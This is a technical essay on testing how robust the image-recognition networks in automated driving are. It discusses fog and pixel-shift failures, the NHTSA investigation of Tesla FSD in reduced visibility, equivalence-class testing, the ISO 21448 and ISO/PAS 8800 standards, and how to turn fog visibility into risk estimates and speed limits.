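*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied ImageNet-C's corruptions to object-detection images, including street scenes, and detectors' scores fell sharply. But ImageNet-C's fog does not vary with an object's distance, so the scores may not carry over to real fog.

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) contains street photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness, each with a matching photograph of the same place in normal conditions. Buildings and road markings appear in both, but the traffic has changed. A tester can compare how well a network recognises the same road in fog and on a clear day, but usually can't do this for the same pedestrian.

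Comparisons of simulated and real weather have the same problem. If a detector does worse in real fog than in simulated fog, the simulation may be too mild, or the real pictures may contain more distant cars. To separate these explanations, a tester needs pictures of the same scene in real and simulated fog of the same density, for example with parked cars and dummies on a test track.

### From a wrong frame to a wrong manoeuvre

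A car's software can include a tracker, so the car doesn't have to act on each frame separately. The tracker uses an object's recent positions and speed to predict where it will be in the next frame. If the detector finds a similar object near that place, the tracker updates the estimate. If it finds nothing, the tracker can keep the object for a few frames before dropping it. Shankar and colleagues mention a common problem called flickering, in which detectors miss an object or report a false one in isolated frames or groups of frames. A tracker can smooth out errors in isolated frames.

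How well a tracker makes up for missed detections depends on whether the misses persist from frame to frame. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and the tracker drops her after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing her in any given five consecutive frames is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. Now suppose the detector still misses her in 5% of frames overall, but each miss has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The chance becomes 0.05 × 0.8⁴, or about 2%, which is more than 65,000 times as high.

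Failures that depend on an object's exact position are likely to come and go, because that position changes relative to the network's sampling grid as the car moves. Low sun, fog or dirt on the lens, however, can last for many seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels less than a metre between frames at 30 frames per second, but 83 metres in three seconds. The tracker cannot follow a pedestrian the detector never finds.

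Stable errors are worse for a tracker than scattered ones with the same overall rate, because averaging predictions over time doesn't remove them. If a classifier labels a pedestrian as a post at every small offset, the averaged prediction is still "post".

Other sensors can help for the same reason that independent frames do. Radar measures the distance and speed of objects from radio echoes, and sun glare doesn't affect it. If a camera and a radar each missed 1 vehicle in 100 for unrelated reasons, only 1 vehicle in 10,000 would be missed by both. Extra cameras help less in fog because it degrades all their images at once. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) combines recordings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, for use in bad weather.

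### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. It uses only cameras to detect what is ahead. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating FSD on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

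On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage covering 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The alleged defect was at first a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. It is now a more specific failure of the degradation detection system, the part of FSD that should detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver. The case is thus mainly about whether FSD detects when its cameras are impaired, not how often it misclassifies objects.

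NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA found that in the crashes it had reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes NHTSA found through Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

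NHTSA also found that Tesla began to remove radar in mid-2021 and introduced the degradation detection system as part of that change. Tesla began work on an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

NHTSA writes that the data "raise concerns" that FSD fails to detect poor visibility or to warn drivers properly, but it has not confirmed this. It also believes there may have been more crashes than it knows of, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, adds that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle.

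Many of the 24 requests in that letter concern basic facts about performance. NHTSA wants to know:

- how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- how long it takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver
- how many pictures of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test the detection of poor visibility
- how often that detection is right, raises a false alarm or misses a problem
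- why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime

NHTSA also asks about "direct photon counting", which Tesla has presented as a way to eliminate the effect of glare. In March, the regulator did not know when Tesla had released this update or which cars had it.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) gave it until 23 September for the one about changes meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, still treats the investigation as open.

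### Limits of the crash records

To calculate a failure probability from the nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles, NHTSA would need to know how far the cars drove with FSD in fog, glare or dust, and how often a driver prevented a crash by taking over. It has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by weather. NHTSA also defines reduced visibility to include only conditions that the car can't clear, and notes that wipers and headlights may clear ordinary rain and darkness. The records therefore provide little information about a class such as "pedestrian in light rain".

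A crash record alone also can't show why FSD missed a vehicle. Glare may have saturated the camera, leaving no trace of the vehicle in the image. The vehicle may have been faintly visible, but the network failed to recognise it. Or the network may have recognised it in too few frames for the tracker to keep it. NHTSA's phrase "lost track of or never detected" covers all three possibilities.

Engineers could distinguish between them if they had the original recordings and the software version the car was running. They could first check whether a person can see the vehicle in each frame, then run the frames through the network to find where detection fails. They could then shift those frames by a pixel or reduce the haze. If the vehicle reappeared after a one-pixel shift, that would suggest the sensitivity to exact position that laboratory studies describe. Detection that returned only when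 the haze was much thinner would suggest that the weather had reduced the contrast too far.

NHTSA has requested video and vehicle logs for the crashes, but the public may never see them. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nearly all of the 55 documents on the public investigation page are completely redacted or contain Tesla's requests for redaction.

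## What scattered failures imply for testing by equivalence classes

Crash records rarely show why a network missed something, so most of the evidence that it works has to come from tests before the car goes on sale. Testers who divide the possible inputs into equivalence classes face the following argument:

1. One passed test can stand for a whole class only if the class is a uniform region.
2. Requirements describe classes in human terms, such as "pedestrian in light rain".
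3. Networks are right on some members of such classes and wrong on others, even among slight variants of one picture.
4. Therefore, one passed test doesn't establish that the network is right on the rest of the class.

A class is mixed if even one picture in it gets the right label at one offset and a wrong label at another. In the tests by Shifman and Weiss, DINOv2 kept its label under every one-pixel shift for about 93% of photographs. If each photograph independently has a 7% chance of changing label, a class of 100 has only about a 0.1% chance of containing none that change. The chance that the class is uniform is slightly higher, because some labels change from one wrong answer to another. A class such as "pedestrian in light rain" covers far more than 100 pictures, so under the same assumption it is even less likely to be uniform.

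### A hundred classes with one test each

Researchers worked out what such classes are worth for conventional programs long before anyone applied them to image classifiers. Suppose a tester has 100 classes of equal size and draws one random test from each, and the program fails on 1% of all inputs. If θᵢ is the failure rate in class i, her chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ₁) × (1 − θ₂) × ... × (1 − θ₁₀₀)

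If she ignores the classes and draws 100 tests at random from all inputs, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. If she uses the classes, the chance depends on where the failures are, as the table shows.

| Classes that contain failures | Failure rate in those classes | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 20% | 67.2% |
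| 10 | 10% | 65.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% |

If all classes have the same size and get the same number of tests, testing by classes is at least as likely to find a failure as random testing, and equally likely if the failures are spread evenly. Weyuker and Jeng (1991) established this general rule in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, and Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) restate it in *Proportional sampling strategy*.

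Most of the advantage disappears once the failures are spread across even a few classes. A network that can't recognize objects in thick fog may fail on nearly every image in one class, and a single test from that class will probably expose the problem. Failures that depend on an object's exact position can occur in both sunshine and rain, so they are closer to the case in the bottom row.

When classes differ in size, running one test per class can be much worse than random testing. Suppose one class contains half of all inputs and all of the failures, and 2% of its inputs fail. A single test there has a 2% chance of finding a failure, compared with 63.4% for 100 random tests drawn from all inputs. Chen and colleagues show that when nothing is known about the failures, the only safe rule is to allocate tests in proportion to class size. Any other allocation does worse than random testing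 for some arrangement of failures.

They also describe a version that suits rotations well. The tester divides the range into as many equal parts as she has tests, and draws one test at random from each part. With 60 tests of rotations up to 30 degrees either way, she would draw one angle from each 1-degree interval. In experiments on published programs with deliberately inserted errors, this method beat random testing by about 7.5% on average and by 27% at best.

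Researchers disagreed about how far these results count against testing by classes. Hamlet and Taylor varied the assumptions of an earlier simulation and found random testing at least 80% as effective as testing by classes in every case. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) calls some earlier conclusions about inefficiency incorrect. Gutjahr (1999) objects that the comparisons treat failure rates as known with certainty, which favours random testing.

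Suppose instead that each of the 100 classes independently has a 1% chance of failing on every input and otherwise fails on none. One test per class finds a failure whenever there is one, which is 63% of the time. A hundred random tests find one only 47% of the time, because they can miss every faulty class. Classes that really are uniform are therefore useful even if the tester doesn't know which ones fail.

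### Finding failures or showing that they are rare

Hamlet and Taylor distinguish testing to find failures from testing to show that a program is reliable. To find failures, a tester should choose inputs that are likely to cause them, but to show reliability she needs many more inputs, and they must represent ordinary use. If she runs one test in each of 100 classes and all of them pass, she can be confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. To be 99% confident that it is below one in a million, she needs about 4.6 million passed tests, and choosing the classes cleverly closes very little of that gap.

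Uniformity mattered less for finding failures than they expected. In their simulations, making the failure-prone classes much less uniform reduced the effectiveness of class testing by at most 22%. Having a few classes with failure rates far above the average helped more. They therefore recommend aiming tests at suspect parts of a program, such as a routine written by the project's least experienced programmer.

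A network has no such routines, but its testers can still have good reasons to suspect where it will fail. Azulay and Weiss found that one-pixel shifts changed the labels of unusual pictures far more often than those of typical ones, so a class of unusual pictures is a good place to look for errors. Scattered failures weaken equivalence classes much more as a way to show that a network has no errors than as a way to find them.

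### Failures concentrated in a few pictures

One objection is that the mixed results come from a minority of pictures. Engstrom and colleagues found that networks misclassify most photographs at few points of the grid but some at many, and the results on video suggest a similar concentration. If the network also has low confidence on the fragile pictures, a tester could put them in a separate class and treat the rest as uniform.

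This would help her find failures. Suppose 1% of all pictures fail, and the 5% on which the classifier is least confident account for 80% of those failures. The failure rate is then 16% in the low-confidence class and about 0.2% elsewhere. If she draws 50 of her 100 test pictures from the low-confidence class, she is almost certain to find a failure.

But the other class still fails on about 1 picture in 475, so one passed test doesn't show that the rest of the class will pass either. Azulay and Weiss found that confidence is only a partial guide to stability. And the car will still encounter the low-confidence pictures that a guarantee excludes, some of which may show the distant pedestrian it most needs to detect.

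### Is 98% uniform enough?

A tester may not need a perfectly uniform class. Being right on 98% of a class may be good enough for a network that sorts photographs, and the tester can check that rate by sampling.

This reply is sound, but accepting it means giving up the idea that one test per class is enough. A class with 2% failures passes a single random test 98% of the time, and a class with 20% failures still passes 80% of the time, so one pass hardly distinguishes the two. To show with 95% confidence that a class's failure rate is below 2%, a tester needs 149 random tests without a failure, or 14,900 tests for 100 classes.

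A separate dispute is whether any known failure rate is acceptable. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, read ISO 26262 as treating every failed software test as serious, whatever the safety rating. On their reading, the standard tolerates a very low rate of random hardware faults because nobody can eliminate them, whereas programmers can remove any software error they know about. A trained network is software, but its errors are more like hardware faults, because developers can't correct each one without risking changes elsewhere.

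### Classes that come with a guarantee

Testers could also redraw the classes to fit what they can prove. A certified range of rotations is a uniform region, so it needs no further tests. Hamlet and Taylor noticed the same thing about ordinary programs, where proving that the classes are perfect amounts to proving the program correct. However, every new picture needs its own certificate, so the number of classes becomes a problem.

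Invariance by construction goes further, because it applies to pictures that nobody has tested. With polyphase sampling, the result of one test holds for all cyclically shifted copies of a suitably sized picture, apart from rare ties. This refutes the third premise for those copies, but not for crop shifts, rotations or different pedestrians.

Salay and Czarnecki recommend choosing a type of model with the required invariances built in, and give convolutional networks as an example of equivariance to translation. Strides break that equivariance, so a tester has to check whether the particular network is equivariant, and to which kinds of shift.

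### Pictures that people find ambiguous

Some of the misclassifications may not be real failures, because a large rotation or a strong blur can make a picture hard for people to recognize too. Engstrom and colleagues say that people usually find an image similar after a small rotation, but they tested only networks.

Ambiguous pictures would have to be very common for uniformity to hold in these results. ResNet-50's accuracy was about 45 points lower on the full grid than on unmodified photographs. Even if half of that loss came from pictures that people couldn't label, the remaining 22 or so points would be genuine errors.

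This objection is weaker for one-pixel shifts. If a person can't tell two pictures apart, any ambiguity in one is also in the other, so there is no reason to treat them differently.

Ambiguous requirements cause more trouble. People may disagree, for example, about whether someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. The tester then can't say exactly which pictures belong to the class, regardless of how the network handles them.

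### Boundary values and missing specifications

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) sorted the standard's 34 techniques for individual software components by whether they apply to machine learning. They judged that about 40% don't apply at all, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes. But they counted boundary value analysis as directly applicable, because it treats the program as a black box.

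They are right that a tester can carry out the technique on a network, for example by checking the label at exactly −30 and 30 degrees. But her conclusions about the angles in between depend on how the program works. The ticket program uses the same comparison for every age from 16 to 64, while nothing similar connects a network's answers at those two angles.

Salay and Czarnecki trace the problem to the lack of a specification. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can state completely what each component should do, but nobody can write down rules that pick out every pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki calculated how many of the standard's testing methods remain usable, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, 52% remain usable, even if people can interpret the model. With a specification, 97% remain usable, even if nobody can interpret the model. These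 percentages measure whether testers can use the methods, not how much a passed test proves.

Salay and colleagues propose a partial specification as a remedy. One example is the rule that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, which a system can use to reject some false detections. Another kind of rule lists changes that must not alter the label, such as adding snow to a street scene. Salay and Czarnecki use the term "known unknowns" for new examples that are similar enough to known ones that the correct label carries over automatically.

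Such rules let testers generate and label thousands of pictures without human help. The correct label carries over from the original picture to the snowy one, but the network's answer may change, so the tester has to run the network on both.

Both papers assess the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which has since been revised. The underlying gap seems to remain, judging by the review of earlier work in *TopoMap* (2025).

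### Two versions of the claim

Scattered failures may mean only that a tester can't identify a neural network's uniform regions from the requirements. The claim that networks have no such regions is stronger and may overstate what the failures show.

A construction by Hamlet and Taylor shows that the strong claim is false. They group inputs that have the same correct output and the same actual output. For a classifier, all pictures of pedestrians that it labels "pedestrian" form one class, and all those it labels "post" form another. Each class is uniform by definition. But Hamlet and Taylor call such a partition "perfectly useless for testing", because the tester has to run the classifier on a picture to know which class it belongs to.

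*On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* similarly assumes that an ordinary program's inputs divide into uniform regions of any number and size, and that the tester doesn't know beforehand which regions contain errors.

The strong claim also fails for more useful regions, such as the certified rotations of one picture. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), which concerns driverless freight trains, challenges the assumption that nobody can calculate equivalence classes for a convolutional network. It puts two pictures in the same class if one can change gradually into the other while the network classifies every picture along the way as "obstacle". Some pairs of "obstacle" pictures have no such path between them, so these pictures form several separate classes.

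The proposed statistical test builds on the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to get at least one item of every kind. With 100 equally likely classes, the average is about 519 draws. If one class turns up only once in 10,000 pictures, finding it takes 10,000 draws on average.

The network gives the same output for every picture in each of these islands, but it is right about all of them or wrong about all of them only if every picture really shows an obstacle. The islands are also specific to one trained network. As Salay and colleagues point out, retraining can produce a different network even from the same data, and the tester would then have to calculate the islands again.

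The weaker claim is compatible with all of these regions, because they come from a proof about one picture, from the architecture or from the network's answers, not from the wording of a requirement. A tester who starts from "pedestrian in light rain" still has to sample the class to find out how often the network fails in it.

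## Triggering conditions in driving standards and measured sensitivity

The main standard on the limits of driving systems is built around conditions that a person can name, such as "pedestrian in light rain". Studies of small shifts and corruptions measure sensitivity in pixels and severity levels, which don't translate directly into such conditions. Carmakers therefore have difficulty relating the studies' results to the standard.

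### How ISO 21448 proceeds

ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics and software. But a network can miss a pedestrian in fog even when the camera works and the software runs as written. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards of this kind in systems ranging from driver assistance to full automation. ISO lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input among the possible causes of hazardous behaviour, and considers such causes particularly relevant to machine learning.

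ISO defines a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario" that "serves as an initiator for a subsequent system reaction". The reaction must contribute to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to prevent or handle foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep.

A triggering condition does harm only by activating a weakness in the system, which ISO calls a functional insufficiency. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The weakness is inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake. ISO does not specify that circumstance, which could be low sun or the exact position of the sign in the image.

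The standard's procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Specify what the function should do and under which conditions.
2. Identify the hazards and decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.
3. Look for possible weaknesses and triggering conditions, and judge whether the system's response to them is acceptable.
4. If it isn't, improve the system, restrict its use or hand control to the driver.
5. Test the known scenarios, first for sensors, planning and actuators, then for the whole system.
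6. Estimate the remaining risk from hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified.
7. Decide whether the evidence supports a release, and keep monitoring cars on the road.

Step 6 is the hardest because testers can't list conditions they don't know about. They can drive for long periods, run simulations and watch for surprises, but rare conditions may not turn up. If a condition occurs once in 10,000 hours on average, a 1,000-hour test has about a 10% chance of including it. Even if the condition does occur, the system may happen to cope, and then nobody notices that the condition is dangerous.

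In these terms, NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns two possible weaknesses that glare can trigger at the same time. The car may fail to detect a vehicle ahead, and it may fail to detect that its cameras' view is impaired.

### What the standards require about perturbations

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It is a "publicly available specification", which is less formal than a full standard. ISO says it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because the uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too quickly. Each manufacturer has to make a safety argument for its own project, so it must choose and defend its own perturbations and limits.

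For more guidance on robustness, ISO refers to a series it publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Part 1, a technical report by ISO/IEC (2021), gives an overview of existing methods. Part 2, by ISO/IEC (2023), covers mathematical proofs. One example is the property that a correctly classified picture of a car keeps its label under every rotation within 5 degrees. ISO/IEC warns that such a guarantee doesn't extend to other pictures, which is also the main limit of the certificates described earlier.

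Part 2 also requires developers to specify the network's domain, the inputs it is meant to handle, by clearly defined attributes. An example for face recognition specifies faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face visible. With a similar definition for pedestrians, testers could agree on which pictures belong to the class, though the class still wouldn't be uniform.

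Part 3 covers statistical tests and is still a draft. The version by ISO/IEC (2025) comes closest to a testing procedure for perturbations:

- Specify the perturbations in advance, including their type, variability and intensity, and justify the choice.
- Set and justify the pass thresholds before running the tests.
- Test each perturbation separately where possible, then test meaningful combinations, such as fog at night.
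- After deployment, collect data from actual use regularly and check them against the same thresholds.

The draft doesn't set the thresholds, and the measures it allows can disagree. One measures how far performance drops, while another counts the individual tests that fail. In tests by Wani and colleagues, cyclic shifts lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy by only 0.3 points but changed at least one answer for 16.8% of images. The model would therefore pass a one-point limit on the drop in accuracy but fail a 5% limit on the share of images whose answer may change. A manufacturer could justify either limit, so following the draft would not by itself guarantee stable answers.

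UL 4600's central requirement is a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use and environment. According to the scope text on GlobalSpec, the standard covers operation with inaccurate, incomplete or misleading sensor data, as well as the effects of imprecise simulation models. A manufacturer that relies on simulated fog should therefore expect to explain why the simulation is good enough.

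UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) assumes that the vehicle drives without human supervision. ISO 21448 also covers systems that a driver must supervise, such as Tesla's.

Aviation guidance, by comparison, treats small input changes and adverse conditions separately. In the second issue of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define the conditions in which a learned component will operate, then to verify its stability and robustness. Stability means that small changes to the input cause only small changes in the output, which would cover one-pixel shifts. Robustness concerns adverse conditions, which would include dense fog. Applicants must still show that their tests cover the relevant conditions.

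Several of the driving documents are being revised. ISO began studying a working draft of the second edition of ISO 21448 on 3 July 2026, and the 2022 edition remains in force until the new one replaces it. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered projects for part 1 (definitions and concepts) and part 2 (general requirements) of a full ISO 8800 standard. Part 2 will apply to any AI technology and leave details for machine learning to later parts, so it is unlikely to settle which image perturbations to test. *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, a project entry from DIN, Germany's standards institute, shows that work on a report about these methods and metrics began in June 2026.

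ISO/IEC's draft on statistical tests reached the close of voting on 28 April 2026. The third edition of UL 4600 dates from March 2023.

### Fog in metres and fog in levels

A manufacturer might list "pedestrian in fog" as a triggering condition and want to know how often its network fails. ImageNet-C has five levels of fog, but they are program settings with no physical unit. Fog on a road is measured by its visibility, the distance at which an object's contrast falls to a stated threshold, here 5% of its value in clear air.

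In the fog formula of Kar and colleagues, I = R × t + A × (1 − t), the share of light that gets through is t = e^(−βd), where β is the fog's thickness and d the distance. Subtracting the fog's colour A from both sides gives

I − A = (R − A) × t

The difference between the object and the fog behind it therefore shrinks to a share t of its original value. At the visibility distance V, that share is 5%:

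e^(−βV) = 0.05, so β = ln 20 / V

For a visibility of 100 metres, β is about 0.030 per metre. The share of contrast left at any distance d is

e^(−βd) = 0.05^(d/V)

At 50 metres, the remaining contrast is 0.05^0.5, or about 22%. A pedestrian's coat that differs from the background by 100 brightness steps in clear air differs by about 22 steps in this fog.

| Visibility | Contrast left at 25 m | At 50 m | At 100 m |
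|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 22% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 100 m | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 200 m | 69% | 47% | 22% |

The 22% in every row can mean a visibility of 50, 100 or 200 metres, depending on the object's distance. ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance, so nobody can convert its level 3 into a visibility. A tester who finds that a network fails at level 3 still doesn't know whether the car can drive safely at a visibility of 100 metres.

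The specification also has to include the contrast threshold used to define visibility. If "100 metres visibility" means that 2% of the contrast is left at that distance instead of 5%, the fog is thicker, and an object at 50 metres keeps only 14% of its contrast.

Kar and colleagues' 3D fog could be graded by visibility in metres, because the fog's thickness, β, determines how far one can see. A β of 0.02 per metre, for example, gives a visibility of about 150 metres. But they matched their severity levels to ImageNet-C's rather than to chosen visibilities. A carmaker with measured distances could generate fog for visibilities of 200, 100 and 50 metres and report a failure rate for each.

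That would fix the unit, but a correct formula for contrast would not prove that the pictures are realistic. Real fog can be patchy, headlights at night light up the fog in front of the car, and the camera adjusts its exposure to the scene.

### From a failure rate to a risk

ISO defines risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. For one triggering condition and one kind of injury, the expected number of injuries is

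injuries per year = encounters per year × P(perception fails in an encounter) × P(injury after a failure)

The following numbers are invented. A car drives 400 hours a year, 4 of them in fog, and in those 4 hours it twice comes upon a person in its path. Perception fails to find the person in time in 1 of 1,000 such encounters, and 1 in 10 of these failures leads to an injury. The result is

2 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0002 injuries per year

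That is one injury per 5,000 years of driving for a single car, or 200 injuries a year for a fleet of a million. A manufacturer would have to repeat the calculation for other conditions, avoid counting the same encounters twice, and compare the total with the limit it set at the start.

Each factor needs different evidence. Weather and traffic records give the number of encounters. The chance of injury after a failure depends on speed, braking, other sensors and whether the driver takes over. Corruption tests can help estimate only the middle factor, the share of encounters in which a car fails to find a person in time. But they measure the share of photographs given a wrong label, which is different because an encounter lasts many frames and a car may be able to brake without the exact label.

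Splitting the risk into factors makes testing more practical. The manufacturer would need about 6 million hours of driving without an injury to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than the invented rate of 1 injury in 2 million hours. It would need about 3,000 representative encounters in fog without a failure to show with the same confidence that perception fails in fewer than 1 of 1,000 such encounters. It could stage many of these on a test track, though a small set of dummies and places would not represent all pedestrians.

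The middle factor also depends on how thick the fog is. Suppose 90% of the encounters happen in light fog, where perception fails in 1 of 10,000, and 10% in thick fog, where it fails in 1 of 100. The overall failure rate is then 0.109%, and thick fog accounts for about 92% of the failures. Averaging the two rates equally, as ImageNet-C does with its severity levels, would give 0.505%, nearly five times the actual rate. If thick fog were more common than light fog, equal weights would give too low a rate. Using a benchmark average in a risk estimate therefore requires replacing its equal weights with how often each severity occurs on the road.

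### Why a one-pixel shift is hard to list

Fog is uncommon, and a driver can see it and decide to slow down. Small shifts, such as a shift of one pixel, happen in nearly every frame while the car moves, and nobody would mention them when describing the scene. A list of triggering conditions might include "pedestrian crosses at dusk" but is unlikely to include "pedestrian's left edge lies 17.3 pixels from the border".

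ISO's definition doesn't strictly exclude such an entry, because its definition of a scene can include aspects of the vehicle itself. But the entry would be useless, because it would apply to one version of one network, and the car couldn't avoid the position or warn the driver about it.

It makes more sense to treat sensitivity to position as a weakness of the system, since ISO's term "performance insufficiency" covers limits of technical capability. Fog or dusk remains the triggering condition. The tester estimates the failure probability for each condition by averaging over the positions where the pedestrian is likely to appear in the image. This method uses the results of random sampling directly and doesn't need a separate entry for every pixel.

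The objection to an average miss rate is that it doesn't show which misses persist, and a tracker can't smooth those out. Suppose network A misses each pedestrian at 2% of positions, while network B misses the same 2% of pedestrians wherever they appear. Both miss 2% on average, but as the car moves, A's misses are usually brief, while B keeps missing the same people.

Network A's errors can also last. When the car is waiting at a crossing and the pedestrian stands still, her position in the image may hardly change. If the network fails at that position, it can keep missing her until something moves. The chance of a lasting miss then rises from almost nothing to as much as 2%. A useful test report would give the average failure rate and how long failures last, separately for moving and stationary cars.

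This also limits what a manufacturer can conclude from passing the known scenarios in step 5. If it stages "pedestrian crosses in fog" once and the car stops, it has tested only one sequence of positions. As with the equivalence classes discussed earlier, that result doesn't show that the car would stop in other sequences grouped under the same name.

### Requirements based on what people can recognise

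Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose using human vision to set the limits. If a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the network's decision either. They turn this rule into a requirement in several steps:

1. Apply a transformation, such as added noise, at many strengths.
2. Measure how much each version differs visibly from the original.
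3. Ask people to recognise the pictures, and find the amount of change at which their performance begins to suffer.
4. Test whether the network remains reliable up to that limit.

The two kinds of requirement are correctness-preservation, which concerns whether the network still gives the right answer after the image changes, and prediction-preservation, which concerns whether it gives the same answer as before. They correspond roughly to accuracy and consistency.

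Hu and colleagues collected data from about 2,000 people for eight transformations and tested 13 pretrained classifiers. They found reliability gaps that existing test methods had missed. Their proposal also gives a reason for choosing one limit over another, a choice that the draft on statistical tests leaves to the manufacturer. People can't see a one-pixel shift, and it lies well within the limit.

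Human recognition has no single limit, because it depends on the viewing conditions. People in the study by Geirhos and colleagues saw each picture for a fifth of a second, while people in the LAION-C study had 2.5 seconds. A blurred pedestrian may be recognisable only in the longer time. For driving, the tester would have to choose a viewing time, a screen, a distance and a task, and different choices could lead to different requirements. The method is still usable, but the tester should report these choices.

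Human vision may be a poor standard for safety. Drivers crash in fog, so matching them may not be enough. The best models already did better than people on some distortions, such as LAION-C's stickers and geometric shapes, and a car with radar can detect a vehicle that no person can see. A limit based on human vision would therefore allow failures that the manufacturer could have prevented. Such a limit works better as a minimum requirement than as proof that the risk is acceptable.

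The limit also describes only visible change. It does not specify how many metres a driver can see or how often fog occurs, so it gives at most a target for the middle factor of the risk calculation.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) uses a continuous scale of visible change, which allows fairer comparisons between kinds of corruption. The scale doesn't resolve the objections about viewing conditions or about using human drivers as a standard. It also doesn't give a visibility distance, because a near object in thick fog can look as degraded as a distant object in light fog.

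### Turning a perception limit into a speed limit

ISO 21448 also provides for restricting a function instead of improving it, and a limit expressed in physical units makes this possible. Suppose tests on real roads show that a detector finds pedestrians reliably as long as 22% of their contrast remains. At a visibility of 100 metres, it then works up to a distance of 50 metres. If the car needs one second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, its stopping distance at speed v is

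v × 1 + v² / (2 × 7)

On a dry road, the car's stopping distance reaches the detector's range of 50 metres at about 73 km/h, so the car would have to drive more slowly than that. On a slippery road, where it brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, the limit falls to about 59 km/h. If visibility drops to 50 metres, the detector's range halves to 25 metres, and the limit is about 47 km/h even on a dry road.

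Unlike a severity level, a calculation like this connects a measurement of the network to something the car can do. But it assumes that the detector is reliable at the chosen contrast. If the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 at 22% contrast, slowing down to 73 km/h doesn't prevent those misses. A distant pedestrian is smaller in the image as well as paler, so the tester would have to measure failures for combinations of distance and visibility rather than assume that the same contrast always gives the same result.

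The car also has to detect the fog. The ISO/IEC draft allows for systems that achieve robustness by detecting a problem and handing control to a person, in which case the tests have to measure how well the detection works. Some of NHTSA's questions to Tesla are about this kind of detection. A car travelling at 73 km/h needs 50 metres to stop, so a detector that recognises fog only when the car is 30 metres from a pedestrian is too late.
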